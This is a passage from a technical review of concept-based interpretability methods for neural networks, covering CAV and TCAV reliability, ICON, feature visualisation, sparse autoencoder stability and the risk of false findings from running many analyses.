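ICON first looks for a weighted mixture of the concepts and a direction in activation space that vary together as strongly as possible. It then removes what this pair explains and looks for the next pair. Within each mixture, the concept with the largest weight receives credit first, and each later concept gets credit only for what the earlier ones left unexplained. Suppose sex alone explains 50 per cent of the variation along a direction, income alone 40 per cent, and both together 55 per cent. If sex has the larger weight, it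 gets credit for 50 per cent and income for 5. In the opposite order, income would get 40 and sex 15. The data don't determine how to divide the 35 per cent that either concept could explain, so ICON assigns it by convention to the concept with the larger weight.

In simulated images with known answers, ICON's error at the last two layers before the output was 0.34 and 0.22, on a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (complete disagreement). The best of seven other methods scored 0.52 and 0.39. At the output, an ordinary regression measure did slightly better than ICON, with 0.14 against 0.15.

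Rane and colleagues ran a test closer to practice, using skin images. They took a network whose training images contained no microscope lens and tested it on images in which the lens was correlated with melanoma. As that correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.94, ICON always gave the lens less than 1 per cent of the importance in the last two layers. A linear classifier trained to detect the lens gave it up to 12 per cent, and scores from both filter-based and pattern-based CAVs stayed high.

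ICON also suggested that a network trained to detect binge drinking from brain scans was mostly detecting a person's sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell from 60 per cent to 53 per cent, close to guessing. This drop is strong support because it doesn't depend on how ICON divides credit.

Still, the convention can hide a real but weaker influence. In the third version of Elements, red and triangle always occur together, so no analysis of those images could separate the two concepts, and ICON would favour the one with the larger weight. The method also assumes that the layer represents concepts linearly, and it can identify only concepts that the analyst supplies. It does report how much variation remains unexplained, which is about 22 per cent for the output of a network that predicts age from brain scans. Because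 the method only detects correlations, Rane and colleagues present it as a way to find candidates for further tests.

### Where the concept appears

A CAV for a convolutional layer normally has separate entries for each position, so examples with all their stripes on the left give a vector that mostly measures stripes on the left. *Explaining Explainability* shows this with spatial norms. The norm at each position is the square root of the sum of the squared entries for all channels. For example, if a position has entries of 0.3 and 0.4 for two channels, its norm is 0.5. A position with a norm near zero contributes almost nothing to the TCAV score.

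Position dependence can be useful. The researchers trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left" and computed separate vectors for stripes on each side. The left-hand vector scored high for that class, while the right-hand vector's score often didn't differ significantly from those of random vectors. This difference is correct because the class depends on where the stripes are, and a single vector for "stripes" would have missed it. The researchers could not move the objects in ImageNet photographs, so they greyed out either the middle or the edges. For some classes, including anemone fish, one version of a concept scored above the random baseline and the other scored below it.

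Position dependence becomes a problem when it is unintended. In the melanoma study, the vector for "dark borders" had high norms mainly along the top of the image, so it detected borders poorly elsewhere. Randomly flipping the example images made the vector more accurate, though its norms remained lopsided. A single vector can also favour some positions by chance, even when the examples do not. The spatial norms for "striped" formed a different pattern for each random comparison set and became even only after the researchers averaged 30 vectors. They recommend plotting the norms, which takes almost no extra work once the vectors exist.

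### One concept in several layers

The same concept also gives a different vector in each layer, and these vectors belong to different spaces, so the analyst can't compare them by angle. Nicolson and colleagues compare their effects instead. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations a of an earlier layer into those of a later one. Two vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

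for every input. Adding the concept early then has exactly the same effect as adding it late.

Concept vectors v₁ and v₂ from two layers are consistent if adding v₁ to any activation in the earlier layer changes the later layer's activation by v₂. This almost never happens. Suppose f, the function from the earlier layer to the later one, replaces negative numbers with zero, as most layers do. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −2 leaves the output at zero, so no single v₂ fits both cases. The paper proves that consistent vectors exist only if f is linear apart from a component that repeats exactly after each step of v₁, which is very unlikely in a trained network. In a ResNet-50, the stripe vectors of different layers were more consistent than random vectors, but even a vector optimised for consistency left some error.

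TCAV doesn't require exact consistency, since its score depends only on whether a tiny step raises or lowers the logit. For one image, a tiny step along v₁ has the same effect on the logit as a step along Jv₁ in the later layer, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f at that image. The scores can disagree because the analyst computes v₂ separately, and v₂ may point in quite a different direction from Jv₁.

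To measure how often they disagree, the researchers count the layers in which the score lies above the average for random vectors:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers above the baseline − 0.5)|

If six of eight layers lie above it, the result is 0.5. If four do, it is 0.

| | Elements | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept–class pairs | 690 | 96 |
| Average consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
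| Pairs at 0.5 or below | 23% | 14% |
| Pairs at 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

On average, the effect had the same direction in more than nine layers in ten. But an analyst who tests only one layer of a ResNet-50 can't tell whether the concept belongs to the 14 per cent. Even a vector that detects its concept accurately can have this problem. Vectors for stripes were more than 96 per cent accurate in every ImageNet layer tested, yet the last of these layers showed a positive effect on "tiger" and "leopard" while earlier ones showed none. In the melanoma network, the presence of a ruler seemed to raise the malignancy score in one layer and lower it in another, although the two vectors' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

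Computing vectors in several layers, as recommended, exposes contradictions, but agreement between layers is weak evidence that the vectors detect the concept. Scores for many of the clinical signs agreed across layers even though the vectors behind them barely detected the signs. *GCAV* (2025) replaces the separate vectors with one global vector, which makes the scores vary much less from layer to layer. This helps an analyst who needs a single number, but if the layers represent different aspects of stripes, the global vector will hide the difference.

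### The same choices in language models

With a language model, the analyst chooses texts instead of photographs, and also chooses the token (a word or part of a word) at which to read the activations. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested these choices on mathematical concepts, where definitions determine which concepts include others.

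For each of 201 concepts, a language model wrote up to 90 short texts. Gangloff ran the texts through other models, recorded the activations at the last token and subtracted the average over all concepts. The resulting vectors distinguished texts about a concept from other texts with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.79. Simple word statistics from the same texts reached 0.98, so the vectors' AUC doesn't show that they capture more than vocabulary.

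Inclusion between concepts is a harder test. Abelian groups are one kind of group, so texts about abelian groups should score higher on "group" than texts about groups score on "abelian group". This held for only 54 to 59 per cent of 520 such pairs, statistically no better than chance.

Gangloff then asked whether a vector can tell which objects belong to a structure. For example, the integers form an abelian group, but S₃, the group of rearrangements of three things, is not abelian. The test used three vectors, all of them differences of means:

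| Vector | Texts averaged | Token | What is subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Texts about the structure | Last | Average over all concepts |
| Statement | "x is a c", for members x | Last | The same for non-members |
| Question | "Is x a c?", for members x | Name of x | The same for non-members |

The next table gives the AUC for telling members from non-members in the larger model (32 billion parameters). The object texts are passages that discuss an object without naming the structures it belongs to.

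| Vector | Object texts | Statements | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.54–0.59 | 0.45–0.67 | 0.44–0.52 |
| Statement | 0.55–0.76 | 0.80–0.91 | 0.60–0.70 |
| Question | 0.73–0.89 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.82–0.89 |

The model clearly encodes the information, because a linear classifier trained on statements about other structures distinguished true statements from near misses, such as "S₃ is an abelian group", with an AUC of about 0.98. The usual concept vector does not capture it, but the question vector captures much of it at a token before the question names the structure.

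The comparison gives the two new vectors an advantage, because Gangloff built them from examples labelled as members and non-members, whereas the concept vector came from general texts. The statement vector may also partly represent truth, since all its positive examples are true and all its negative ones false. Neither new vector got more than two of six difficult pairs, such as the integers and S₃, right on the object texts. The texts, token and subtraction all changed at once, so the experiment doesn't show which matters most. Gangloff proposes testing every combination.

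### Training the network again

All these results concern a trained network. Would a finding still hold if someone trained the same architecture on the same data from a different random seed?

The angle between the old and new vectors doesn't show whether they mean the same thing. Suppose the second network is identical to the first except that two units have swapped places. The vector for stripes is (1, 0) in one and (0, 1) in the other, so their cosine similarity is zero although the networks behave identically. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) makes this argument for any rotation of the activation space and compares the classifiers' predictions instead. TCAV scores can also be compared between the networks, because a rotation turns the gradient and the concept vector together.

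Some evidence suggests that concepts remain readable across training runs. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) measured how well researchers could predict chess concepts from the activations of AlphaZero, a game-playing system, and a second training run gave matching results. *PolyPythias* (2025) trained language models of five sizes from ten seeds each and found performance and internal representations largely stable, with some exceptions. Neither result shows that a concept affects the output the same way in each run. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) gives reason to doubt this, because it found that networks with nearly identical performance sometimes relied on different input features, with the initial weights causing the most variation. However, it studied methods that score parts of the input, not concept vectors.

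In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) tested these effects directly, on a small scale. Their network detects atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, in ten-second stretches of electrocardiogram from 84 day-long recordings. They trained it five times, with different initial weights and data order each time, and computed TCAV scores for three concepts in three layers. They built the concept vectors only from stretches without fibrillation, to keep the vectors from just representing the diagnosis. In the first network, this precaution alone changed three of the nine results and reversed the sign of one.

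The table shows in how many of the five networks each concept had a significant effect.

| Concept | Layer | Positive | Negative | Not significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing of beats | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| | Middle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| | Final | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Abnormal beats | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| | Middle | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| | Final | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Distance to a rhythm change | Early | 2 | 3 | 0 |
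| | Middle | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| | Final | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Jennah and colleagues count three replications, four reversals and two inconclusive cases. But their own rule requires a replication to be significant in all five networks, and only two results, both from early layers, meet it.

The reversals may overstate the instability. Comparing 200 concept scores with 200 random ones can make very weak effects statistically significant, as with the t-test over 500 runs, so some of the opposite signs may mean little. If only averaging and a weighted sum follow the final layer, scores there are all-or-nothing, which may also exaggerate small differences. The researchers warn that five networks of one design can't establish how common reversals are.

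A reversal could mean that the networks use the concept differently, or that the vectors contain different mixtures of correlated concepts. Changing the spacing of the beats in a recording and observing each network's output would help distinguish these explanations. If a hospital is examining only the network it uses, a different result in a retrained copy doesn't refute its finding, but does rule out the broader claim that networks trained for this task treat irregular timing the same way. The hospital would have to repeat the analysis after every retraining.

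## Pictures of concept directions

Nobody can tell from a concept vector's hundreds or thousands of numbers whether it represents stripes or something that tends to occur with them. An analyst can optimise an image for the vector, which might help show what it represents.

### Inner product or cosine

The program needs a single number to increase. If a(x) stands for the layer's activations on image x and v for the concept vector, the usual choices are

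inner product = a(x) · v

cosine = a(x) · v / (|a(x)| |v|).

The inner product measures how far the activations reach along v, and the cosine measures how closely they point the same way. For v = (0.8, 0.6), three images might give these values:

| Activations | Inner product | Cosine | Inner product × cosine⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 8 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| (4, 3) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| (0.04, 0.03) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

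The inner product is higher for the first image, which excites only one of the two units. If one unit is much easier to excite than the others, the picture of a direction can become a picture of that unit. The cosine is high when the activations are in the right proportions, however weak they are, so a nearly blank image scores as well as a clear one. Multiplying the inner product by a power of the cosine, as in the last column, favours images whose activations are both strong and in the right proportions.

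A cosine below 1 doesn't mean that the search failed, because a cosine of 1 is often impossible. In the example of three equally common colours, the vector for red was (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). If the units can't go below zero, the highest possible cosine is 0.82, with activations of (1, 0, 0).

The concept vector can also depend on position. If the concept examples had stripes on the left, the objective rewards stripes on the left, while random shifts during optimisation work against this. Averaging the vector over positions removes the conflict, but also removes any information about where the concept belongs.

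### Corgis, huskies and random directions

Kim and colleagues used optimised images to check whether their CAVs matched the intended concepts, and concluded that they did. Starting from a random image, they optimised patterns for the CAVs of knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies. They also published further pictures for every GoogLeNet layer they studied.

The check has two weaknesses. The researchers knew what each picture was supposed to show, and they did not compare the pictures with ones made for random directions. About 120 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are dog breeds, so a network trained on ImageNet may well produce dog-like pictures for many directions.

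Random directions can look meaningful. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared single units with random directions in a handwritten-digit classifier and in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. For each unit or direction, they found the images outside the training set whose activations had the highest inner product with it. The top images shared a visible feature for both units and random directions. For one random direction, they were digits with a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, but they judged the images by eye, without counting anything.

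In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted the concepts that individual units detected. They used images in which people had marked the regions showing each of 1,197 concepts. For each unit, they compared the marked regions with those where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent. The unit counted as a detector if the overlap was more than 4 per cent of the two regions' combined area. They then randomly rotated the axes of an AlexNet layer, so that each of its 256 new axes was a mixture of the old units. This reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80 per cent.

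The rotation loses no information. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that AlexNet reached 51.7 per cent accuracy after its later layers were retrained on rotated activations, against 51.9 per cent with the original axes. The original axes are unusually easy for people to interpret, but the network could perform nearly as well without them.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests differ. It is much easier for a direction's top few images to share some property than for the direction to mark out a named thing in the right part of an image. Bau and colleagues also counted distinct concepts, so a set of random directions that mostly detected sky would have scored badly even if every one of them was interpretable. *Feature Visualization* reports from experience that random directions often look interpretable, but less often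 than units, which fits both studies. However, it gives no rates, and it shows hand-picked random directions. The researchers also admitted that they had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions, or whether particularly meaningful ones exist.

### How much a recognisable picture proves

A calculation with invented rates shows why this matters. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate vectors represent their concepts and the other 80 are no better than random. The last column gives the probability that a vector represents its concept if its picture passes the test.

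| What happens | Meaningful vectors | Random vectors | Probability that the vector is meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture shows something recognisable | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| A viewer who knows the intended concept sees it | 60% | 20% | 43% |
| A viewer who doesn't know the concept names it | 60% | 2% | 88% |

In the first row, 16 meaningful vectors and 32 random ones pass, so two thirds of the recognisable pictures come from random vectors. A recognisable picture raises the probability that a vector is meaningful only from 20 to 33 per cent. The last test is far stronger if nobody has told the viewer what to look for, because a random vector will rarely produce the particular thing the analyst had in mind.

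The real rates depend on the network, the layer and the optimisation settings, so an analyst has to measure them by making pictures for random directions under the same conditions. A vector of random numbers may point in a direction along which photographs hardly vary. The difference between the means of two random sets of photographs gives a fairer comparison, because it is computed in the same way as the CAV.

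Shuffling the labels, as in the permutation test for TCAV scores, is a stricter control. The photographs stay the same, so if the picture still shows stripes, the stripes don't depend on the labels and may come from a general tendency of the layer or from the optimisation.

When the analyst repeats fitting the vector with new comparison examples, the starting image should stay fixed. The analyst can then keep the vector fixed and change the starting image. If both change at once, a difference between two pictures could come from the vector or the starting image.

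Sorting photographs by their cosine similarity to a CAV can also show what the vector represents. Kim and colleagues did this with images they had not used to compute the CAV. When they sorted striped images by a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the vector partly represents suits and ties. When they sorted neckties by a "model women" vector, the top three showed women wearing neckties. The first ranking shows that cloth with no executive in it also scores highly on the "CEO" vector, a flaw that an optimised image of a suit might not have exposed. Images from the middle of a ranking are also worth checking, because a direction can be easy to interpret at its extremes but mean little in between.

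Another control is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found directions by grouping similar activations, then tested them with an automated version of the task in which people predict a unit's response from reference images. The directions were more predictable than single neurons, especially for colours. But they also had an advantage in networks with random weights, so part of the advantage comes from the images or the architecture rather than from training.

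### Directions without labelled examples

Grouping activations is one way to find directions without naming a concept first. Another is matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations A by a product:

A ≈ ZDᵀ

Each row of A holds the activations for one image or patch, each column of D is a direction, and Z gives the weight of each direction in each row of A. For example, the directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), each with a weight of 1, add up to the activations (2, 2, 2). Non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative numbers in Z or D, so no direction can cancel out part of another.

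*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that several popular methods solve this problem under different restrictions. K-means clustering allows each row only one direction. Principal component analysis requires the directions to be perpendicular. Sparse autoencoders limit how many directions are active at once and use a small network to compute Z.

Fel and colleagues, who developed MACO, a method that fixes an image's frequency content, made pictures of concept directions. They extracted concepts from a ResNet50 with CRAFT, a method based on non-negative matrix factorisation. They then optimised images to match each concept's activation pattern and placed each image beside the natural patches that most activated the concept. Their paper shows the two most important concepts for each of five classes, and a website covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

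They present these pictures as a protection against confirmation bias. A viewer who sees only the patches might settle on the wrong shared property, and the optimised image provides a check. This works when the patches and the image suggest different properties, but a viewer who has just seen a mosaic of dog ears will probably find ears in the image beside it. It would be better to have viewers describe the image before they see the patches. MACO's published scores and its test with people covered only class outputs, so they provide no evidence about the concept pictures.

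### Autoencoder features and raw channels

A sparse autoencoder has a separate vector for detecting each feature and for adding it back:

z = σ(Wa + b), â = Dz + c

The encoder W turns the layer's activations a into feature activations z, σ sets most of them to zero, and the decoder D rebuilds the activations as â. Row i of W detects feature i, and column i of D is the direction that feature i adds to â. The difference between these two vectors is similar to that between filter-based and pattern-based CAVs, and an analyst has to choose which one to visualise.

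In their study of Stable Diffusion, Szokalski and Modrzejewski optimised images to raise zᵢ, which depends on the encoder, but used the decoder direction to boost the feature in the starting images. They compared this with optimising the raw channels of the same layer. After tuning the settings on 30 channels and 30 features, they made pictures from five starting images per target, at up to three stages of the generation process. They compared these by eye with dataset images and with the pictures the generator produced while they boosted the target. The table shows their four main cases.

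| Target | Optimised images | Dataset images | Highest activation | Normal level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 25 | Mixed eyes, noses, paws, fur and feathers | Dogs, cats and bears | 14.3 | 3–5 |
| Channel 1214 | Butterfly shapes at one stage, noise at two | Varied | 11.7 | 2.5–3.5 |
| Feature 9984 | Diagonal strokes at every stage | Varied subjects along one diagonal | 10.6 | At most 3–4 |
| Feature 10331 | A human figure at two of three stages | Human figures in many styles | 6.7 | – |

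The researchers also found clear pictures of roses and waterfall foam for other autoencoder features, and attribute the difference in clarity to the autoencoder.

The comparison can't isolate that cause. Raw channels received a smoothing penalty and smoothed gradients, while autoencoder features received a penalty on the mean and spread of the image code. The setting for boosting the target in the starting images was also ten times higher for autoencoder features. The researchers reasonably tuned each method separately to give it a fair chance, but this left several differences besides the autoencoder. They also report no success rate for either kind of target. Channel 25 may be less of a failure than they suggest, because a channel that responds to animals in general could well produce a mixture of animal parts.

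The evidence for features 9984 and 10331 is stronger. Boosting them produced mostly uniform images, without a consistent diagonal or a human figure, so the optimisation must have added these. The diagonal was also hard to spot in the dataset images because their subjects varied so much. Mirroring those images should reduce the feature's activation, which is easy to test.

Even a clear picture of an autoencoder feature needs a random control. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns were restricted to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and did about as well at editing the network's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*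 (2025) found that autoencoders for networks with random weights can receive similar interpretability scores to those for trained networks. These results suggest that features can look meaningful even when training has contributed little, though the scores don't come from optimised images.

The encoder is also fragile. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a language model's input could alter the autoencoder's features in most of the scenarios they tested, while the model's own activations barely changed. They doubt that such features are suitable for monitoring models without further processing. If image autoencoders are equally fragile, an image optimised to maximise a feature may reflect a flaw in the encoder rather than what the network responds to. Analysts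 can check this by measuring how far the image moves the layer's activations along the decoder direction.

### Whether retraining finds the same directions

If an autoencoder's directions are properties of the network, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find them again. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares pairs of autoencoders that differ only in their random seed. It matches their features one to one and counts a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) extends such comparisons to two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2, and two language models. The studies measure agreement differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

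| Study | Activations from | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 30% of features shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 42% of features shared |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2 | 52% reappear in at least 95% of runs, 10% in at most 5% |
| *Archetypal SAE* | DINOv2 | Average cosine of 0.54 between matched directions |
| Choi and colleagues | Four image and language networks | Average cosine of about 0.71 for six standard types |

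Retraining therefore recovers some directions reliably and others hardly ever. More training helps only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of features in the GPT-2 study were still unstable after ten billion training tokens. An older type of autoencoder that penalises the total activation had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for the type in the table.

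Paulo and Belrose found that many features with no counterpart in another run were easy to interpret, so a single run misses some interpretable features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* offers an explanation for why features differ between runs. If several features lie in one plane, different pairs of directions can describe that plane equally well, and each run may find a different pair. In a simulation with 100 known features, the 20 that lay in one plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. The unstable features of GPT-2 also occupied similar regions of activation space from run to run. For such features, a set of pictures from across the shared region would be more informative than a picture of one direction.

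Other methods find more similar directions from run to run. In *Archetypal SAE*, matrix factorisation reached an average cosine of about 0.93 between runs, but explained only 55 to 67 per cent of the variation. The paper's own autoencoder, which builds each direction from averages of real activations with a small correction, also reached about 0.93 and explained 89 per cent. However, the published code starts each direction at one of a fixed set of cluster centres, so runs that share those centres also share a starting point, which would make their results more similar.

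Choi and colleagues replaced the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input and raised the average cosine to 0.84. They also show that a high average can be misleading. On CLIP, removing the penalty on similar directions increased agreement from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 directions were then duplicates.

Agreement between runs is still a better test than a recognisable picture. In simulations by Choi and colleagues, autoencoders that agreed more between runs recovered the true directions better (correlation 0.90). When researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 model with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic explanations of the features could still score highly.

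An analyst can therefore train a second autoencoder before making any pictures and start with the directions that both autoencoders contain. Directions matched at a cosine of 0.7 can still be about 45 degrees apart, more than the 39 degrees that reversed the sign of a concept's effect in the two-unit example. Optimising an image for each direction in a matched pair, from the same starting image, would show whether the two directions produce similar images.

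## The researcher's own revisions of the method

To produce a feature visualisation, an optimiser follows a written formula to change an image until it strongly excites the unit. Researchers also change the optimiser, trying new penalties, transformations and step counts until they judge that the images look right. Readers of the published work usually see only the settings the researchers kept.

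### Crook's argument

Crook (2021), in *Iterative Tweaking and the Interpretation of Feature Visualization*, examines what the second search does to the evidence. The essay appeared on 19 August 2021 on the website of the research group Explainable Intelligent Systems. Its argument has four steps:

1. Researchers keep a change to the method only if it makes the pictures more intelligible to them.
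2. The published pictures are therefore intelligible partly because researchers selected the method for that purpose.
3. An analysis can test a hypothesis only if the researchers specified it in advance.
4. Intelligible pictures therefore can't confirm that the network's features are intelligible, or that a unit does what its picture suggests.

For the first step, Crook quotes the advice in *Feature Visualization* that "useful" pictures require a prior, a regulariser or some other constraint, and points out that "useful" means useful for human understanding. The main example is fine, high-frequency patterns, which units respond to strongly. Researchers work hard to remove these patterns, although nobody has conclusively shown that networks ignore them in ordinary photographs.

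The third step comes from statistics. Crook compares the network to an experiment's data, the visualisation procedure to the statistical analysis, and the picture to the result. The researcher's sense that a picture is intelligible corresponds to the threshold for statistical significance. A psychologist who tries one analysis after another until the result is significant hasn't tested the hypothesis, and neither has a researcher who adjusts the optimiser until the picture shows a dog.

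### How far the argument reaches

The first step is broadly right about the early work, but not about every study. Longon, for example, reduced the random shifts because this made the images' activations more accurate, even though it made the images harder to interpret.

The second step matters more when researchers tune the method separately for each unit. *Feature Visualization* has an appendix with pictures of every GoogLeNet channel. If two channels have the same settings and starting image, any difference between their pictures, such as fur in one and footballs in the other, must come from the channels. But suppose a researcher tries 20 settings on a single unit, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of producing something recognisable by accident. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

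Tuning a method to produce clear pictures makes clarity weaker evidence that a unit is intelligible, though it doesn't make the pictures false. Suppose half of a layer's units are intelligible, and an untuned method gives clear pictures for 60 per cent of the intelligible units and 10 per cent of the others. A clear picture then raises the probability that a unit is intelligible from 50 to 86 per cent. If tuning raises the two rates to 95 and 80 per cent, a clear picture raises the probability only to 54 per cent, even if every picture of an intelligible unit is correct.

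Some saliency maps still looked plausible for randomised networks. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that these maps often resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. People naturally notice edges, so the maps looked right whatever the network had learned.

A method that researchers tuned by eye can still be tested fairly afterwards. In the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, the optimised pictures raised people's accuracy well above chance, which pictures that were attractive but uninformative about the channel would not have done. The optimised pictures helped only a little in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, which nobody could have predicted from how clear they looked. Zimmermann and colleagues decided which participants to exclude before collecting any data, using five checks such as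 a minimum score on very easy trials. Crook gives late changes to such rules as an example of how researchers reach significance.

Crook concludes that feature visualisation shows the most intelligible facet of what a unit does. This may overstate what the method shows, because a clear picture need not show anything the unit normally responds to. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example from Huszár of a neuron that responds to random static. The "optimal" image for it may be a plain grey square, which is intelligible but looks nothing like static.

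### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploratory analysis, which looks for hypotheses, but not for confirmatory analysis, which tests a hypothesis with a procedure fixed in advance. Their reason is that optimised images and photographs produced very different activations in their experiments. Crook reaches nearly the same position by considering how researchers develop the methods, and regards exploration as a necessary first step when nobody can yet state a clear hypothesis.

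If an analyst relies on a picture, calling it exploratory is not enough. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) argues that a chart becomes a hypothesis test once a viewer who expected something else draws a conclusion from it. In its study, people often treated slight visual differences as real findings and based their next steps on them. An analyst does the same when they see a dog's head in a picture, name the unit "dog head detector" and then look for the units connected to it.

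To confirm the idea, the analyst has to turn it into a prediction that could fail. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* calls for a stable unit, a predictable effect of an intervention and clear criteria for success. "This unit is important for recognising dogs" is too vague. A better prediction is "In photographs of dogs, covering the eyes lowers this unit's activation more than covering an equal area of fur." Leavitt and Morcos also recommend stating a rival hypothesis, for example that a direction across many units matters more than any single unit. If so, removing the direction should reduce accuracy on the relevant images more than removing the unit does.

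Researchers who study neural networks have an advantage over psychologists because they can collect new observations with very little effort. They can form a prediction from one set of photographs and test it on another.

### Ninety analyses of one concept

An analyst names a concept vector before computing it, so the vector can seem intelligible without any tuning. This may be why, as *Probing the Probes* observes, researchers rarely question vectors computed from labelled examples or check them with feature visualisation. But an analyst can still keep adjusting the analysis until the score looks right. Kim and colleagues present users' ability to refine their concepts while testing hypotheses as an advantage. They published only vectors that passed their significance test, so readers can't tell how many failed.

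Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes affect a class, and in fact they don't. The analyst tries five layers, three estimators, three comparison sets and two collections of striped photographs, which makes 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 90 analyses. If each has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive and all are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.99.

The tests will produce 4.5 false findings on average, so an analyst who reports only the best result will almost always have something to report. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this problem on a language model with random weights. Its researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and checked whether many directions in each layer correlated with the review being positive. Several correlations were significant at the 5 per cent level, although the model had learned nothing.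 The researchers deliberately left out the usual correction for multiple tests, which they expected would remove these findings.

The 90 analyses are not independent, because they share a network and many photographs. The next table shows how this dependence changes the result, assuming normally distributed test statistics and the same correlation between every pair.

| Correlation between tests | Chance of at least one false finding | Average number of false findings, if there are any |
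|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 22% | 21 |
| 1 | 5% | 90 |

Correlation between analyses makes it less likely that an analyst will get any false findings, but the average number of false findings stays at 4.5, so they come in larger groups. With a correlation of 0.9, an analyst who finds a false effect will typically find it in about 21 analyses, and could easily mistake this for repeated confirmation.

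Some choices add much more risk of a false finding than others. Wenkmann and Garreau found that different estimators give very similar vectors, so trying all three probably adds little. If the three always agreed, 30 separate analyses would remain, with a 79 per cent chance of a false finding if they were independent. Using a second collection of concept photographs adds more risk because its results are more independent: two collections can give nearly perpendicular vectors for the same concept.

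The calculation also assumes that each test has a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The usual t-test over 500 runs can have a far higher rate, as in the example with meaningless concepts, in which case even a single analysis may carry too high a risk of a false positive.

Dividing the threshold by 90, to about 0.0006, protects against false findings but is too strict when the tests are strongly correlated. The analyst can instead choose one summary in advance, such as the average score over all 90 analyses, then shuffle the concept and comparison labels 20 times, repeating all the analyses and recalculating the average each time. If the real average is further from 0.5 than all 20 shuffled averages, the p-value is 1/21, just under 5 per cent. Shuffling accounts for the correlations and takes 1,800 extra analyses, which is feasible with a difference of means.

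### Reporting every analysis

An analyst can also publish all the results. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes this approach, called multiverse analysis, in social science. Researchers list the decisions they could have made differently, find legitimate alternatives, discard implausible combinations and run the rest.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) applied it to circuit discovery, which searches a network for a small set of connections that accounts for a behaviour. Mahale fixed the plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, on one task in GPT-2 small, an early language model. About half the combinations gave no circuit. Among the other 7,561, any two led to different conclusions 73 per cent of the time. The most common conclusion (41 per cent) was that the behaviour lies mainly in the early layers, and the next most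 common (28 per cent) was that it lies in the late layers.

Standardising the most influential setting, the measure used to evaluate circuits, reduced disagreement only to 59 per cent. Much of the remaining disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at which layers they were in, disagreement fell to 27 per cent, against 38 per cent for random circuits. The method therefore finds some real structure, but a single analysis does not identify it reliably.

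These figures come from one model and one task and don't carry over to concept vectors, but Mahale's warning about how to read them still applies. The analyst chooses which settings to include, so the analyses are not a random sample, and the share that agree is not the probability that a conclusion is true. Adding a fourth estimator that nearly duplicates the third would give that estimator's results more weight without adding much evidence. The total can also hide a pattern. If 45 of the 90 analyses show a positive effect, the evidence may look evenly divided even if all 45 used the same one of the two collections of striped photographs. The analyst should therefore report the results separately for each setting.

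### What to fix and what to report

*Explaining Explainability* reviewed published uses of CAVs in computer vision. It named nine papers that could have benefited from checking for entangled concepts, eight from checking for dependence on position, and six from checking for consistency across layers.

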